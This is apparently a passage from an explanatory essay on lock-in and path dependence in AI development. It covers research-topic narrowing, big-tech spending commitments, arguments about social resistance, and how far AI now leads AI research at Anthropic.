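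Neural networks became the leading technique in AI some time ago. In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos sorted a large collection of AI papers by subject and measured how varied the subjects were. The variety had stopped growing in the preceding years, although researchers were publishing far more. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of subjects than purely academic work and had more influence. It concentrated on neural networks that need huge amounts of data and computing power, and included less work on other methods and on AI's effects on society.

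The measurement dates from two years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how narrow the field is now. It also doesn't prove lock-in, since researchers may have moved to neural networks simply because they worked better. But rival methods have received little of the money that might have improved them, as happened with the steam car.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had also promised more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

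The same data centre can train a more powerful model, run existing models for customers or help design medicines, so the spending commits these companies to computing on a vast scale but not to building AI that improves itself. The pressure to build it comes more from the bills, because a company that owes this much needs products that customers will pay a great deal for.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, names path dependence and lock-in among the social forces that will shape AI. He also thinks many forecasts underestimate how strongly people will resist. People respond to what they expect a technology to do, so opposition can grow before the technology arrives and change its direction. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. He argues from sociology and history and does not measure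 how locked in AI is. Coxon's resignation and the statement against Anthropic are the kind of reaction he has in mind, though neither has yet changed AI's direction.

Some choices look much more settled than others:

| Choice | State in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large neural networks as the basic technique | Looks fixed | They have had most of the money, staff and specialised chips for years |
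| Computing on a vast scale | Mostly fixed | Leases run for up to 30 years |
| How developers train models | Open | RLHF went from an experiment to one method among several in about seven years |
| Military use | Open, but harder to reverse | At least four companies that had banned it changed their policies between 2024 and 2026 |
| Who can block a dangerous model in the United States | Open | Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a court to do it, but Congress has passed no such law |
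| Whether AI takes over AI research | Open, perhaps not for long | AI already does much of the work |

The last of these is probably the most urgent. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, Mint reports, but it led only 26 per cent of AI development tasks, according to Calvin's list. People still direct most of the research, so the company could limit Claude's role and carry on more slowly. That will become harder as Claude leads more of the work, because the company's researchers will get less practice doing it themselves.
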